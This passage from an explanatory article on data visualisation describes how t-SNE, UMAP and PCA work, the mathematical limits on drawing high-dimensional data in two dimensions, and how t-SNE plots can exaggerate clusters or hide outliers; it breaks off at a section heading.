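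$$q_{ij}=\frac{\big(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\big)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\big(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\big)^{-1}}$$

The program then moves the dots to make the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities as small as possible:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This measure penalises separating true neighbours much more than placing unrelated items side by side. If a pair has p = 0.1 in the data but only q = 0.01 in the picture, its term in the sum is 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23. If the two values are swapped, the term is slightly negative, −0.023. The second mistake still carries a small penalty, because the q values must add up to 1 and any excess is missing from other pairs.

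The optimisation behaves as if there were a spring between every two dots. The spring pulls them together if their affinity in the picture is too low and pushes them apart if it is too high. Van der Maaten and Hinton started with a tiny random cloud of dots and adjusted it 1,000 times. For the first 50 adjustments they multiplied all the $p_{ij}$ by 4, which they call early exaggeration. This pulls neighbours into tight clumps with empty space around them, so whole clumps can still move past each other into a better arrangement.

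### The crowding problem

t-SNE's predecessor, stochastic neighbour embedding, used bell curves for the picture as well, and its dots tended to bunch up in the middle. The reason is that a plane has too little room at moderate distances. A ball of radius r in m dimensions has a volume proportional to $r^m$. Doubling the radius makes a disc 4 times as large, but it makes a ten-dimensional ball 1,024 times as large. So if items are spread evenly in ten dimensions, about 1,023 of them lie between distance 1 and distance 2 for every one that lies closer. In the plane, the ring between those distances has only three times the area of the disc inside it.

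If the picture shows the short distances correctly, most of the moderately distant items must be placed much too far out. Each is then pulled weakly towards the centre, and there are enough of these pulls to squeeze the dots together and close the gaps between natural groups. Van der Maaten and Hinton put the intrinsic dimension of handwritten digits, the number of independent ways in which the images vary, at about ten, so the example is realistic for MNIST.

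The Student t-distribution helps because it has a heavy tail, meaning it falls off slowly at long range. A bell curve of width 1 is 55 times lower at distance 3 than at distance 1. The Student curve takes until distance 10.4 to fall by the same factor. Items that are moderately far apart in the data can therefore sit far apart in the picture without creating a pull. The drawback is that a distance three times as long in the data can become ten times as long on the page.

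In a test on 6,000 MNIST digits, t-SNE separated the ten digits almost perfectly, while Sammon mapping produced a ball in which only the 0s, 1s and 7s stood somewhat apart. Neither method used the labels, which were only for colouring the dots. Van der Maaten and Hinton also tried a version of t-SNE that takes information about neighbours from all 60,000 training images. When they gave each digit the label of its nearest dot in that picture, the error rate was 5.13%, compared with 5.75% when they used the nearest image in all 784 dimensions. This is strong evidence that t-SNE can preserve neighbourhoods, at least for digits, but it isn't evidence about the gaps between groups. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that you can't always tell from the picture how strongly the data cluster.

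### UMAP

UMAP stands for uniform manifold approximation and projection. In *UMAP*, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive the method from topology but also describe it as two operations on a graph, a network of items joined by links. UMAP first links each item to its k nearest neighbours, then arranges the network on a plane.

Each link has a weight between 0 and 1. If ρᵢ is the distance from item i to its nearest neighbour, the weight of the link from i to j is

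$$w_{i\to j}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

and the program chooses σᵢ so that the k weights add up to $\log_2 k$. For the item with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, and k = 3, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, so even an extreme outlier has a full-strength link to something.

As with t-SNE, the weights in the two directions can differ. UMAP combines weights a and b into a + b − ab, the probability that at least one of two independent events with probabilities a and b happens. A link with weights of 0.41 and 0.5 gets a combined weight of 0.71.

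Calling the combined weight μ and the similarity of the two dots in the picture ν, the stated objective is to minimise the cross-entropy

$$\sum_{i<j}\left[\mu_{ij}\log\frac{\mu_{ij}}{\nu_{ij}}+(1-\mu_{ij})\log\frac{1-\mu_{ij}}{1-\nu_{ij}}\right]$$

where $\nu_{ij}=1/(1+a\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2b})$ and a and b are constants that control the shape of the curve. The first part of the sum is large when linked items are far apart in the picture. The second part is large when items without a link are close together.

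Calculating the second part for every pair would take too long for large data sets, so the program picks a link, pulls its two dots together, and pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen dots (five by default). This makes UMAP fast. In tests by McInnes and colleagues, it arranged all 70,000 MNIST digits in 87 seconds, while a standard t-SNE program took 1,450 seconds.

The shortcut also changes what UMAP optimises, as Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, show. Pairs without a link should repel with a weight of 1, but with random sampling the average weight is only about

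$$\frac{(d_i+d_j)\,m}{2n}$$

where $d_i$ is the sum of the weights of item i's links, m is the number of random dots per link and n is the number of items. For MNIST with k = 15 this is roughly 0.0003. With so little repulsion, the best similarity for a linked pair is no longer μ but μ divided by μ plus this small number. A weak link of 0.17 then has a target of 0.998 and a full link a target of 0.9997. The carefully calculated weights hardly matter, and the program mostly reproduces the bare list of who is linked to whom.

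Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this on data from worm cells by inverting the weights, so that the most distant of each cell's neighbours had the strongest link. The picture was about as good as before, if not better. They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points that formed a broad ring on a plane, with the original positions as the starting layout. Although the data was already two-dimensional, UMAP shrank the ring's width almost to a line. A thin strand in a UMAP picture may therefore have been much wider in the data.

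UMAP and t-SNE both preserve neighbourhoods and largely ignore longer distances, but UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, de Bodt and colleagues found that UMAP separated large topics more clearly, while t-SNE showed smaller ones, such as individual countries, more clearly. In their measurements on four data sets, t-SNE kept the largest share of each item's ten nearest neighbours, and PCA and MDS had the highest correlation between distances in the picture and in the data.

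### Which axes have a meaning?

Each axis of a PCA plot is a weighted sum of the original columns, and readers can inspect the weights, which are called loadings. In the marks example, the horizontal axis is general ability in mathematics and the vertical axis is drawing. Only the sign of each axis is arbitrary, so a program may put the best pupils on the left.

PCA axes are only as readable as the original variables. For a hidden layer, each axis is still an exact weighted sum, but of 100 neurons that have no names. An analyst can look at the inputs at either end of an axis and guess what they have in common, though the guess needs checking.

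The axes of t-SNE and UMAP pictures have no meaning of their own. Both methods' objectives depend only on the distances between dots, so rotating or mirroring a picture makes it no better or worse. The methods also produce no loadings, because they work from distances between items and never form a weighted sum of columns. McInnes and colleagues recommend PCA or a similar linear method when interpreting the dimensions is critical.

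MDS plots can be rotated freely too, but their distances are meaningful. De Bodt and colleagues suggest labelling PCA axes with their share of the variance and omitting labels such as "t-SNE 1". They also suggest removing the tick marks from t-SNE and UMAP plots, because tick marks encourage readers to measure distances that these methods aren't designed to preserve.

### Settings that change the picture

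PCA has few settings beyond the preparation of the data. With t-SNE and UMAP, the same data can produce noticeably different pictures.

The number of neighbours has the clearest effect. A low perplexity in t-SNE or a low k in UMAP shows fine detail but can break the data into many small pieces, while a high value shows broader structure but blurs the detail. McInnes and colleagues demonstrated the risk of low values with random points spread evenly through a cube. At low k, UMAP turned chance variations in the sample into apparent structure, which they compare to seeing constellations in the stars. UMAP also has a minimum distance setting, which controls how tightly dots can pack together and which they regard as essentially a matter of appearance.

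Starting positions matter because t-SNE and UMAP both improve a layout in small steps and stop when no small step improves it further, even if a better layout exists. The original t-SNE starts from random positions, while UMAP usually starts from a rough layout calculated from its graph, which already has a sensible large-scale arrangement. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) repeats the common view that UMAP preserves global structure better than t-SNE. Kobak and Linderman, whose work Damrich and Hamprecht discuss, attribute this advantage to the starting layout, since t-SNE also captures more global structure when it starts from a similar one. A fair comparison of the two methods would therefore start both from the same layout.

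After the start, UMAP also picks links and repelling dots at random. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, makes a picture repeatable but no more accurate. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of t-SNE's results varied little from run to run, although the layouts could differ. McInnes and colleagues tested stability on a million measurements of blood cells by projecting random subsets and comparing the results with a projection of the full dataset. UMAP was considerably more stable than t-SNE, though its better starting layout may explain part of the difference.

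Many t-SNE and UMAP pictures are made from data that another method, such as PCA, has already reduced to fewer dimensions. Van der Maaten and Hinton first used PCA to reduce their data to 30 dimensions, which saved time and removed some noise. De Bodt and colleagues reduced their cell data from tens of thousands of genes to 50 components. They warn that this step can affect the result, especially if it discards a large share of the variance. McInnes and colleagues found PCA acceptable for data from mouse cells, but in photographs of 100 rotating objects it destroyed much of the structure they wanted to show.

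## Must a two-dimensional picture lose information?

A two-dimensional picture does not always lose information. If the items lie on a plane inside their high-dimensional space, projecting them onto that plane keeps every distance exactly. This is true of any three items, because a plane can always be drawn through three points. With a fourth item, some loss may be unavoidable.

### Equidistant points

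Three points that are all 1 apart form an equilateral triangle. A fourth point at distance 1 from each of them has to sit above the triangle, so the four points form a pyramid. In general, n equidistant points need n − 1 dimensions.

The best flat drawing of four equidistant points is a square, whose longest distance (the diagonal) is √2, or about 1.41, times its shortest. No drawing can do better, because any four points in a plane include three that form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the points form a quadrilateral without dents, its four angles add up to 360 degrees, so at least one is 90 or more. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the three angles around it add up to 360 degrees, so at least one is 120 or more. By Pythagoras, the side opposite such an angle is at least √2 times as long as the shorter of the other two sides.

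The mismatch grows with the number of points. If the shortest distance between n dots on a page is 1, discs of diameter 1 centred on the dots don't overlap. Together they cover n times the area of one disc, so the longest distance between dots must be at least √n − 1. For 10,000 equidistant points, the longest distance in the picture is therefore at least 99 times the shortest.

Exactly equidistant data are rare, but high-dimensional data tend towards this case. A squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension. A sum of two terms can easily be very small or very large, but in a sum of 1,000 independent terms the large and small ones mostly balance out. Suppose that every number describing an item is an independent draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distances between random pairs of items are then:

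| Dimensions | Average distance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.77 | 0.93 | 52% |
| 10 | 4.36 | 0.99 | 23% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 1.00 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 1.00 | 2% |

As the number of dimensions grows, the average distance between pairs of points keeps growing while the spread of the distances stays at about 1, so in 1,000 dimensions nearly all pairs are between 42 and 48 apart. Even so, t-SNE may draw distinct groups from such data.

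Real measurements are not independent. Neighbouring pixels of a handwritten digit tend to be dark together, and the distances between digits, as in Olah's examples, vary much more than they would if the 784 pixel values were independent. How nearly equidistant data points are depends on the data's intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways in which they vary), which can be much smaller than the number of values recorded.

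### How many dimensions do distances need?

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, gives a number of dimensions that is always enough to keep all distances approximately right. For any n points and any error ε between 0 and 1, there is a map f into r dimensions, with r proportional to log n / ε², such that every pair of points x and y satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert x-y\rVert^2\le\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2\le(1+\varepsilon)\lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

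The map can be random. Each of the r new coordinates is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights drawn independently from a bell curve. With suitable scaling, the new squared distance between two points is the old one multiplied by an average of r independent random terms, which is close to 1 if r is large. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, gives an upper bound of $2e^{-crt^2}$ on the probability that this average differs from 1 by more than t, where c is a constant. The bound shrinks so fast as r grows that a modest r is enough to approximately preserve all the distances at once, even for 10,000 points, which have about 50 million pairs. The effect that makes high-dimensional data nearly equidistant also makes random projections work.

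scikit-learn's *johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim*, a function in a popular machine-learning library, calculates a safe number of dimensions with the standard formula:

$$r\ \ge\ \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}$$

For 10,000 points and an error of 10% in squared distances, the formula gives 7,894 dimensions. For an error of 50%, which lets a distance shrink by 29% or grow by 22%, it still gives 442. The formula doesn't include the number of original dimensions, so the result can exceed it. For example, a guarantee at 7,894 dimensions doesn't help reduce representations that have only 768 numbers each.

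A random projection to two dimensions preserves distances very poorly. Only 38% of pairs of points would keep their squared distance within 50% of the original, and only 7% within 10%.

The formula describes what is enough, however, and a cleverer method might need fewer dimensions. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that for some sets of points it can't need substantially fewer. For nearly every useful ε, they showed that there are n points for which any map, however it bends or stretches the space, needs a number of dimensions proportional to log n / ε². They also conjectured the exact growth rate over the whole range of n and ε. Alon and Klartag later proved half of the conjecture, and Jain proved the other half in August 2026. The required number grows in proportion to the smallest of the original dimension, n − 1 and

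$$\frac{\log(2+\varepsilon^2 n)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Jain's proof repeatedly halves the number of dimensions, choosing each step so that the total error stays small. The key construction came from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also produced an essentially identical proof for another researcher, Or Zamir. For 10,000 points at 10% error, the new expression equals 462, compared with 921 for the old one, log n / ε². Both leave out an unknown constant factor, but the result does not bring the worst case anywhere near two dimensions.

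These results are about the worst case, which points that are all the same distance apart illustrate. When 10,000 such points are mapped into 442 dimensions, the longest distance between them need be no more than 1.73 times the shortest, but in a plane it is at least 99 times the shortest.

### Keeping only the neighbours

Users of t-SNE and UMAP can reply that they never wanted all the distances, only the neighbourhoods. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, examine whether this weaker aim is achievable. They represent the data as a network in which any two items either are neighbours or are not. A picture with dots $y_i$ preserves the network if there is some threshold r such that

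$$\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert<r\ \text{ for neighbours,}\qquad \lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\ge\alpha r\ \text{ for all other pairs.}$$

The number α sets how strict the requirement is. At α = 1, anyone could recover the network from the picture by joining all dots less than r apart. At α = ½, two items that are not neighbours may be as close as r/2, so the picture can be ambiguous. Values above 1 require a gap between the distances allowed for neighbours and those allowed for non-neighbours. At α = 2 or above, the task is impossible unless the data consist of separate groups whose members are all neighbours of one another. This is because two items that share a neighbour are each less than r from it, so they can't be 2r apart.

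A two-dimensional picture can show correctly which items are neighbours even when all the items are equally far apart. If that distance is within the cut-off for being neighbours, all the items are neighbours and their dots can go in the same place. Otherwise none are, and the dots can be spaced out along a line.

Stars are much harder. In a star, one item, the hub, is a neighbour of all the others, and none of the others are neighbours of each other. Their dots must all be within r of the hub but at least αr from one another. At α = 1, a plane has room for only five dots around the hub. With six, two of them would be at an angle of 60 degrees or less as seen from the hub, and therefore less than r apart. High-dimensional space has more room. In m dimensions, with the hub at the origin, there are 2m points that lie on an axis at distance 1 from the hub, and they are all at least 1.41 from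 one another.

Snoeck and colleagues turn this into a theorem about typical networks, in which a coin toss decides whether each pair of items are neighbours. In almost all such networks, any two items are neighbours or share a neighbour, so all the dots must be less than 2r apart. Almost all networks of n items also have no group of more than 2√n mutual neighbours. With 10,000 items, a ball small enough to contain only mutual neighbours can hold at most 200 dots, so covering all the dots takes at least 50 such balls.

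Their most general result covers every metric space, which is any set of points with consistent distances, however strange its shape. Because such a space may have no coordinates, they use the doubling dimension. A space has doubling dimension d if $2^d$ balls of half the radius are always enough to cover a ball, and d is the smallest whole number for which this holds. The plane has doubling dimension 3, since covering a disc takes more than four half-size discs but no more than eight. For at least a share $1-2^{-n/5}$ of all networks with n ≥ 82 items, the dimension must be at least

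$$\frac{\log_2 n-2}{2\log_2(8/\alpha)}$$

At α = 1 the bound is (log₂ n − 2)/6. It exceeds 3 only when n is greater than 2²⁰, so the theorem rules out the plane only for more than about a million items. For 10,000 items the bound is 1.9.

The restriction is much stronger in normed spaces, where points have coordinates and distances behave much as they do on a page. If α is above 1, the required dimension grows in proportion to n. The same is true at α = 1 for ordinary straight-line distances, where almost all networks need at least n/15 − ¼ dimensions. Two dimensions are therefore too few for almost all networks of 34 or more items, and three are too few for almost all networks of 49 or more.

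The proof for straight-line distances is a counting argument. Among 34 items there are 561 pairs, so 2⁵⁶¹ networks are possible. A flat picture of 34 dots has only 68 coordinates. A theorem that Hugh Warren published in 1968 implies that these coordinates can produce at most about 2⁵⁰⁹ different patterns of near and far pairs. So fewer than one network in 2⁵¹ has an exact flat picture.

*Embeddings of Graphs in Euclidean Spaces* (Reiterman, Rödl and Šiňajová, 1989) had already used Warren's theorem in the same way. Snoeck and colleagues summarise the earlier result as a minimum of n/15 dimensions for n items, starting at 37 items, which would rule out the plane from that point. The original theorem gives a weaker minimum of n/15 − 1, starting at 38 items. It also defines neighbours by the scalar product, which depends on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them. Switching to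 distances can lower the bound by another 1, in which case the theorem rules out the plane only from 61 items.

If some overlap is acceptable (α below 1), a number of dimensions proportional to log n is enough for every network. The linear growth is therefore needed only when the neighbours must be read off exactly.

### How far do these theorems reach?

Coin-toss networks are very different from the networks that t-SNE and UMAP work with. In a coin-toss network of 10,000 items, each item has about 5,000 neighbours, and two neighbours of the same item are no more likely to be neighbours than any other pair. In real data, two sentences that both resemble a third usually resemble each other.

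Snoeck and colleagues also consider random networks in which every item has the same small number of neighbours. With ten neighbours each and α = 1, their bound rules out the plane only beyond about 52 million items. Warren's theorem gives a stronger limit for exact recovery. There are about $10^{162{,}700}$ such networks on 10,000 items, and at most about $10^{94{,}700}$ of them have an exact flat picture. Even when each item has few neighbours, those neighbours must overlap in an orderly way, as they do for towns on a map, for the network to have an exact flat picture.

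Clusters provide this order only in some cases. Snoeck and colleagues divided the items into k groups and made pairs within a group more likely to be neighbours than pairs from different groups. If all items within a group are neighbours and α is at most 1, the required dimension depends on log k instead of log n. Ten tight clusters then cause little difficulty, because each can shrink to a single point. When α is above 1, this advantage disappears, because members of the same group have different neighbours outside it and a picture with a clear gap has to reflect those differences. At α = 1.5, the dimension must be at least (log₂ n)/4 even for fully connected groups, which rules out the plane beyond 4,096 items.

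This result is less damaging to cluster plots than it may appear. In the model, each item is also a neighbour of a fixed share of all the items in other groups. If that share is 5% and there are ten groups of 1,000 items each, an item has about 450 neighbours outside its own group. Many real clusters are much better separated than this. Snoeck and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that t-SNE recovers the overall grouping when the clusters are distinct enough. A plot can show that grouping correctly and still contain errors in the neighbourhoods within and between clusters.

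The theorems also set a very high standard, under which a picture of 10,000 items fails if even one of its 50 million pairs is on the wrong side of the threshold. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what share of the neighbourhoods a plane can keep, and whether the barrier also applies to data with a smooth, low-dimensional structure.

### Intrinsic dimension

The usual reply to impossibility results is that high-dimensional data can have low-dimensional structure. For example, 784-pixel images of a clock with a single hand are points in 784 dimensions, but only the angle of the hand varies, so the images lie along a closed loop and their intrinsic dimension is 1.

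According to the manifold hypothesis, real high-dimensional data often lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent that looks flat from close up. De Bodt and colleagues note that observations in many fields support the idea that data have a low intrinsic dimension, and that a family of projection methods assumes this.

Even an intrinsic dimension of 2 doesn't guarantee an accurate flat picture. The surface of the Earth is two-dimensional, yet every flat map of the world has to cut it somewhere, often through the Pacific, and places on either side of the cut end up at opposite edges. Similarly, the images of the clock form a ring, which fits on a plane but has to be cut to fit on a line.

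Researchers can estimate the intrinsic dimension from how quickly neighbours get farther away. As in the crowding problem, doubling the radius around an item in d dimensions takes in about $2^d$ times as many other items, so the more dimensions there are, the less distance it takes to reach the next neighbour. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a standard estimator of this kind to the internal states of a language model as it works through school mathematics problems. It uses the 20 nearest neighbours of each item. Writing $r_j(i)$ for the distance from item i to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

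$$\hat d=\frac{1}{\text{average of }\ln\big(r_{20}(i)/r_j(i)\big)}$$

where the average covers all items and, for each item, its 19 nearest neighbours. If the twentieth neighbour is typically 65% farther away than the nearer ones, the average logarithm is 0.5 and the estimate is 2. If it is only 5% farther away, the estimate is about 20. Neighbours at nearly equal distances are thus a sign of many dimensions, as in the table of random points.

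Recent measurements on language models agree fairly well:

- *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions from 5 to 38 in models whose representations contain 768 to 4,096 numbers. For the last layer of one older model, GPT-2 Large, the estimates on five tasks were between 16 and 21.
- *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the layers of six models with 768 to 2,048 numbers per representation. The estimate rises in the early layers and falls towards the end, with a peak of about 19 to 22 in every model.
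- *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) uses 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and models with more than 3,500 numbers per representation. The intrinsic dimension was always orders of magnitude lower, again with a peak in the middle layers.

The exact values depend on what the researchers count as an item. An image model computes one representation per image at each layer, but a language model computes one for every token, which is a word or part of a word. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) therefore argues that researchers studying language models must first decide which intrinsic dimension to estimate. Researchers often use the last token's representation, because the model computes it from all the text so far. The Wikipedia study does this, whereas the study of mathematics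 problems pools the representations of successive tokens in the model's answers, so an estimate from one collection may not hold for the other.

Still, none of these choices has brought the typical figure close to 2. An intrinsic dimension of 20 is low for a list of 2,048 numbers, but it allows arrangements that a plane can't reproduce. In 20 dimensions, an item can have 40 neighbours at distance 1 that are all at least 1.41 from one another, while a plane has room for five at α = 1. Twenty-one items can be equidistant in 20 dimensions, but on a page their longest distance would be at least 3.6 times their shortest. A low intrinsic dimension is a good reason to think that a few dozen numbers could describe a model's representations well, but two would usually be too few.

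## What can be inferred from clusters and gaps in a t-SNE or UMAP plot?

Mathematicians have proved that, under fairly general conditions, t-SNE shows well-separated groups in the data as separate clusters. But most users need to reason in the other direction, from the plot to the data. They see clusters and want to know whether the data contain them, how distinct they are, and whether the gaps mean anything.

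### Real clusters do appear

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) analyses early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE multiplies the affinities to pull neighbours together. It proves that if any two members of a group have an affinity above a certain minimum, the dots of each group shrink exponentially fast into a small ball. The less affinity there is between groups, the smaller the ball. The proof doesn't rule out two groups shrinking onto the same spot, although this is extremely unlikely with random starting positions.

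Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed this gap. They count a cluster as visible if any two of its dots are at most half as far apart as either is from any dot outside it. With early exaggeration, t-SNE very probably makes every cluster visible if the data meet two main conditions:

- Within a group, the squared distances concentrate around one value, b. None is much smaller than b, and each item has at least 51% of its group within a squared distance of b.
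- Between two groups, every squared distance is at least 1 + γ log n times the larger of their two values of b. Here n is the number of items, and γ is smaller the more tightly the distances within groups concentrate.

Groups that t-SNE separates can be surprisingly close together in the original data. In an example from Arora and colleagues, ten bell-shaped clouds of points have centres half a radius apart. Random projection and PCA merge the clouds into one uniform mass, while t-SNE separates them. In high dimensions, nearly all the points of such a cloud lie about one radius from its centre, in directions almost perpendicular to one another. Two points from the same cloud are therefore about √2 = 1.41 radii apart, and two points from different clouds about √(2 + 0.5²) = 1.5 radii. This 6% difference is enough for t-SNE to draw clear gaps.

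Bergam and colleagues cite an earlier study in which t-SNE failed to show clear groups in real data sets, even after reasonable tuning. Those data sets violated the theorem's conditions, so the absence of clusters in a plot is weak evidence that the data have none.

### Measuring how strong a cluster is

Neither theorem covers the inference from plot to data. Linderman and Steinerberger come closest when they conclude that, with suitable settings, k clusters in the plot mean exactly k clusters in the data, but they assume that the data are clustered. Verma states in the lecture slides *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)* that clusters in a t-SNE plot don't imply that the data are clustered.

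To make this precise, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma use the silhouette score, which compares an item's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Let a(i) be the average distance from item i to the other members of its group, and b(i) the average distance to the members of the closest other group. The score of the item is

$$S(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

and the score of a data set is the average over all items. It ranges from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means that the groups are far apart for their size, and 0 means that there is no separation. A negative score means that items tend to be closer to another group than to their own. For the ten clouds, a is 1.41 and b is 1.5, so the score is only about 0.06. Few people who saw the t-SNE plot would guess such a low value.

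### Adding a constant to every squared distance

A t-SNE plot doesn't show how strong clusters are, because adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the affinities unchanged. Suppose an item is at distance 1 from a member of its own group and distance 2 from a member of another group. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. Their ratio falls from 2 to about 1.01, and the item's silhouette score falls from 0.5 to 0.015.

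For any constant C, the affinity after the addition is

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\;e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}=p_{j|i}$$

because the factor containing C appears in every term and cancels. With σᵢ = 1, squared distances of 1 and 4 give affinities of 0.82 and 0.18. Squared distances of 101 and 104 make both exponentials e⁵⁰ times smaller, so the affinities are 0.82 and 0.18 again. The perplexity is also the same, so the program chooses the same width σᵢ. Everything that t-SNE does afterwards depends on the affinities alone, so it can't distinguish the two data sets.

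It is always geometrically possible to add the same positive constant C to the squared distance between every pair of items. If each item is given a new dimension of its own and moved √(C/2) along it, any two items differ in two of the new dimensions, so their squared distance grows by C/2 + C/2 = C.

Independent noise in many dimensions has much the same effect, so this property can be useful. Bergam and colleagues drew samples from two groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more alike as the number of dimensions increased, but the t-SNE plots hardly changed. This helps explain why, as de Bodt and colleagues note, t-SNE tends to handle such data better than MDS does. The property helps t-SNE find faint groups in noisy data, but it also makes those groups look strong.

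### Impostor data sets

t-SNE ignores the overall scale of the data too, because the widths of its bell curves adapt. By shrinking a data set and then adding a constant to the squared distances, anyone can make the distances as nearly equal as they like. Bergam and colleagues call the result an impostor. Their theorem holds for any data set divided into groups of at least two items and any fraction ε between 0 and 1. There is always another data set whose silhouette score is ε times as high and which has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. "Possible" covers every layout in which the optimisation could come to rest, including the best one. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1 can therefore come from data with a score barely above 0.

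The researchers built an impostor dataset for a well-known set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The impostor's clusters were much weaker, but its t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

This is good evidence about the strength of clusters but much weaker evidence about whether they exist. The impostor keeps the order of all the distances, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours as before, and the same groups are present but fainter. It may also need up to 2,637 dimensions, one fewer than the number of cells, and 2,638 points in 50 dimensions can't all be nearly the same distance apart.

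Applying PCA first removes some of the added distance, so the plots no longer match exactly, but this is only a partial safeguard. In tests with 1,000 points from two groups in 100 dimensions, data sets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots after PCA.

A second theorem shows that, conversely, nearly identical data can produce different plots. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce from n items, however different they look, there are two data sets that produce them and whose squared distances agree to within any chosen percentage. The proof makes the points in each data set nearly equidistant in the way just described. As a demonstration, Bergam and colleagues altered the squared distances among 200 equidistant points by at most about 1%, and t-SNE drew strikingly different pictures depending on the alteration.

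The alterations were deliberate, and random noise would be unlikely to produce a particular picture. Still, small differences between nearly equal distances can come from real groups, as in the ten clouds, or from something unimportant, and a clear gap in the plot doesn't show which.

### One added point

A single added point can hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups clearly. When they added one "poison point" at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, although the PCA plot barely changed.

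The poison point works because the centre of a high-dimensional cloud is closer to every point than the points are to each other. If each of the 2,000 numbers varies with a standard deviation of 1, a point is about 45 (√2,000) from the centre of its group but about 63 (√4,000) from another member. As long as the two groups are not too far apart, the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point and takes up affinity that would otherwise connect members of the same group.

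At a perplexity of 1, t-SNE gives all of a point's neighbour weight to its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues prove that, at this setting, a data set with a silhouette score of 0 and one with a score of 0.42 can have exactly the same possible plots after one point is added to each. Nobody uses a perplexity of 1 in practice, but their experiments show similar damage at ordinary settings and with up to 5,000 points.

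A typical extra point changes the layout far less. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) deleted single points from simulated and real data sets and measured how far the remaining dots moved. The change was between 3% and 8% relative to the size of the layout, and mostly shrank as the data sets grew. The poison point is therefore a worst case, which matters most if someone wants to manipulate a plot or if the data happen to include averages of other items.

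Poison points can also degrade the clusters in text data. Bergam and colleagues used a language model to turn each of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into a list of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 poison points, about 10%, halved the silhouette score of the articles in the t-SNE plot. Each point combined the centre of a large group with randomly chosen articles, so that it connected articles on different topics. Adding 1,100 points far from all the articles did not degrade the clusters.

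### Missing outliers

The distant points did so little damage because t-SNE pulls outliers towards the other points. In the data, an item's affinities to all the others add up to 1, however isolated the item is. If its dot were very far from the others in the plot, the dot's affinities would be close to zero, which is too low to match the data, so the optimisation moves it closer.

Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other items by the largest distance among those others (or by 1, if that distance is less than 1). They prove that this number can't exceed 3.266 in a large t-SNE plot, whatever the data. The paper's text gives the limit as about 3.6, but the proof supports the lower figure.

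The theorem alone isn't very worrying, because a dot three diameters away from everything else would still be obvious. The experimental results are more worrying, because the number seldom exceeded 0.2. One test used 5,050 records of financial activity, each described by 30 numbers, and 50 of the records were fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. Someone looking for fraud or faulty data shouldn't conclude from a t-SNE plot that there are no outliers.

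### Does UMAP have the same problems?

The theorems are about t-SNE, and according to Verma's slides there are no comparable theoretical results for UMAP. However, UMAP's formula suggests a similar weakness. UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour before calculating a link's weight, so adding a constant to all the unsquared distances doesn't change the weights, although adding a constant to the squared distances does.

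The experiments by Bergam and colleagues fit this. UMAP's plot of the impostor blood cells looked much like its plot of the real ones, except for the positions of the clusters. Tiny changes to equidistant points again produced very different plots. A single poison point did less damage than in t-SNE, but several could change the shape of the clusters considerably. UMAP also hid outliers, tending to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often left them at the edge.

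### False gaps in ordinary data

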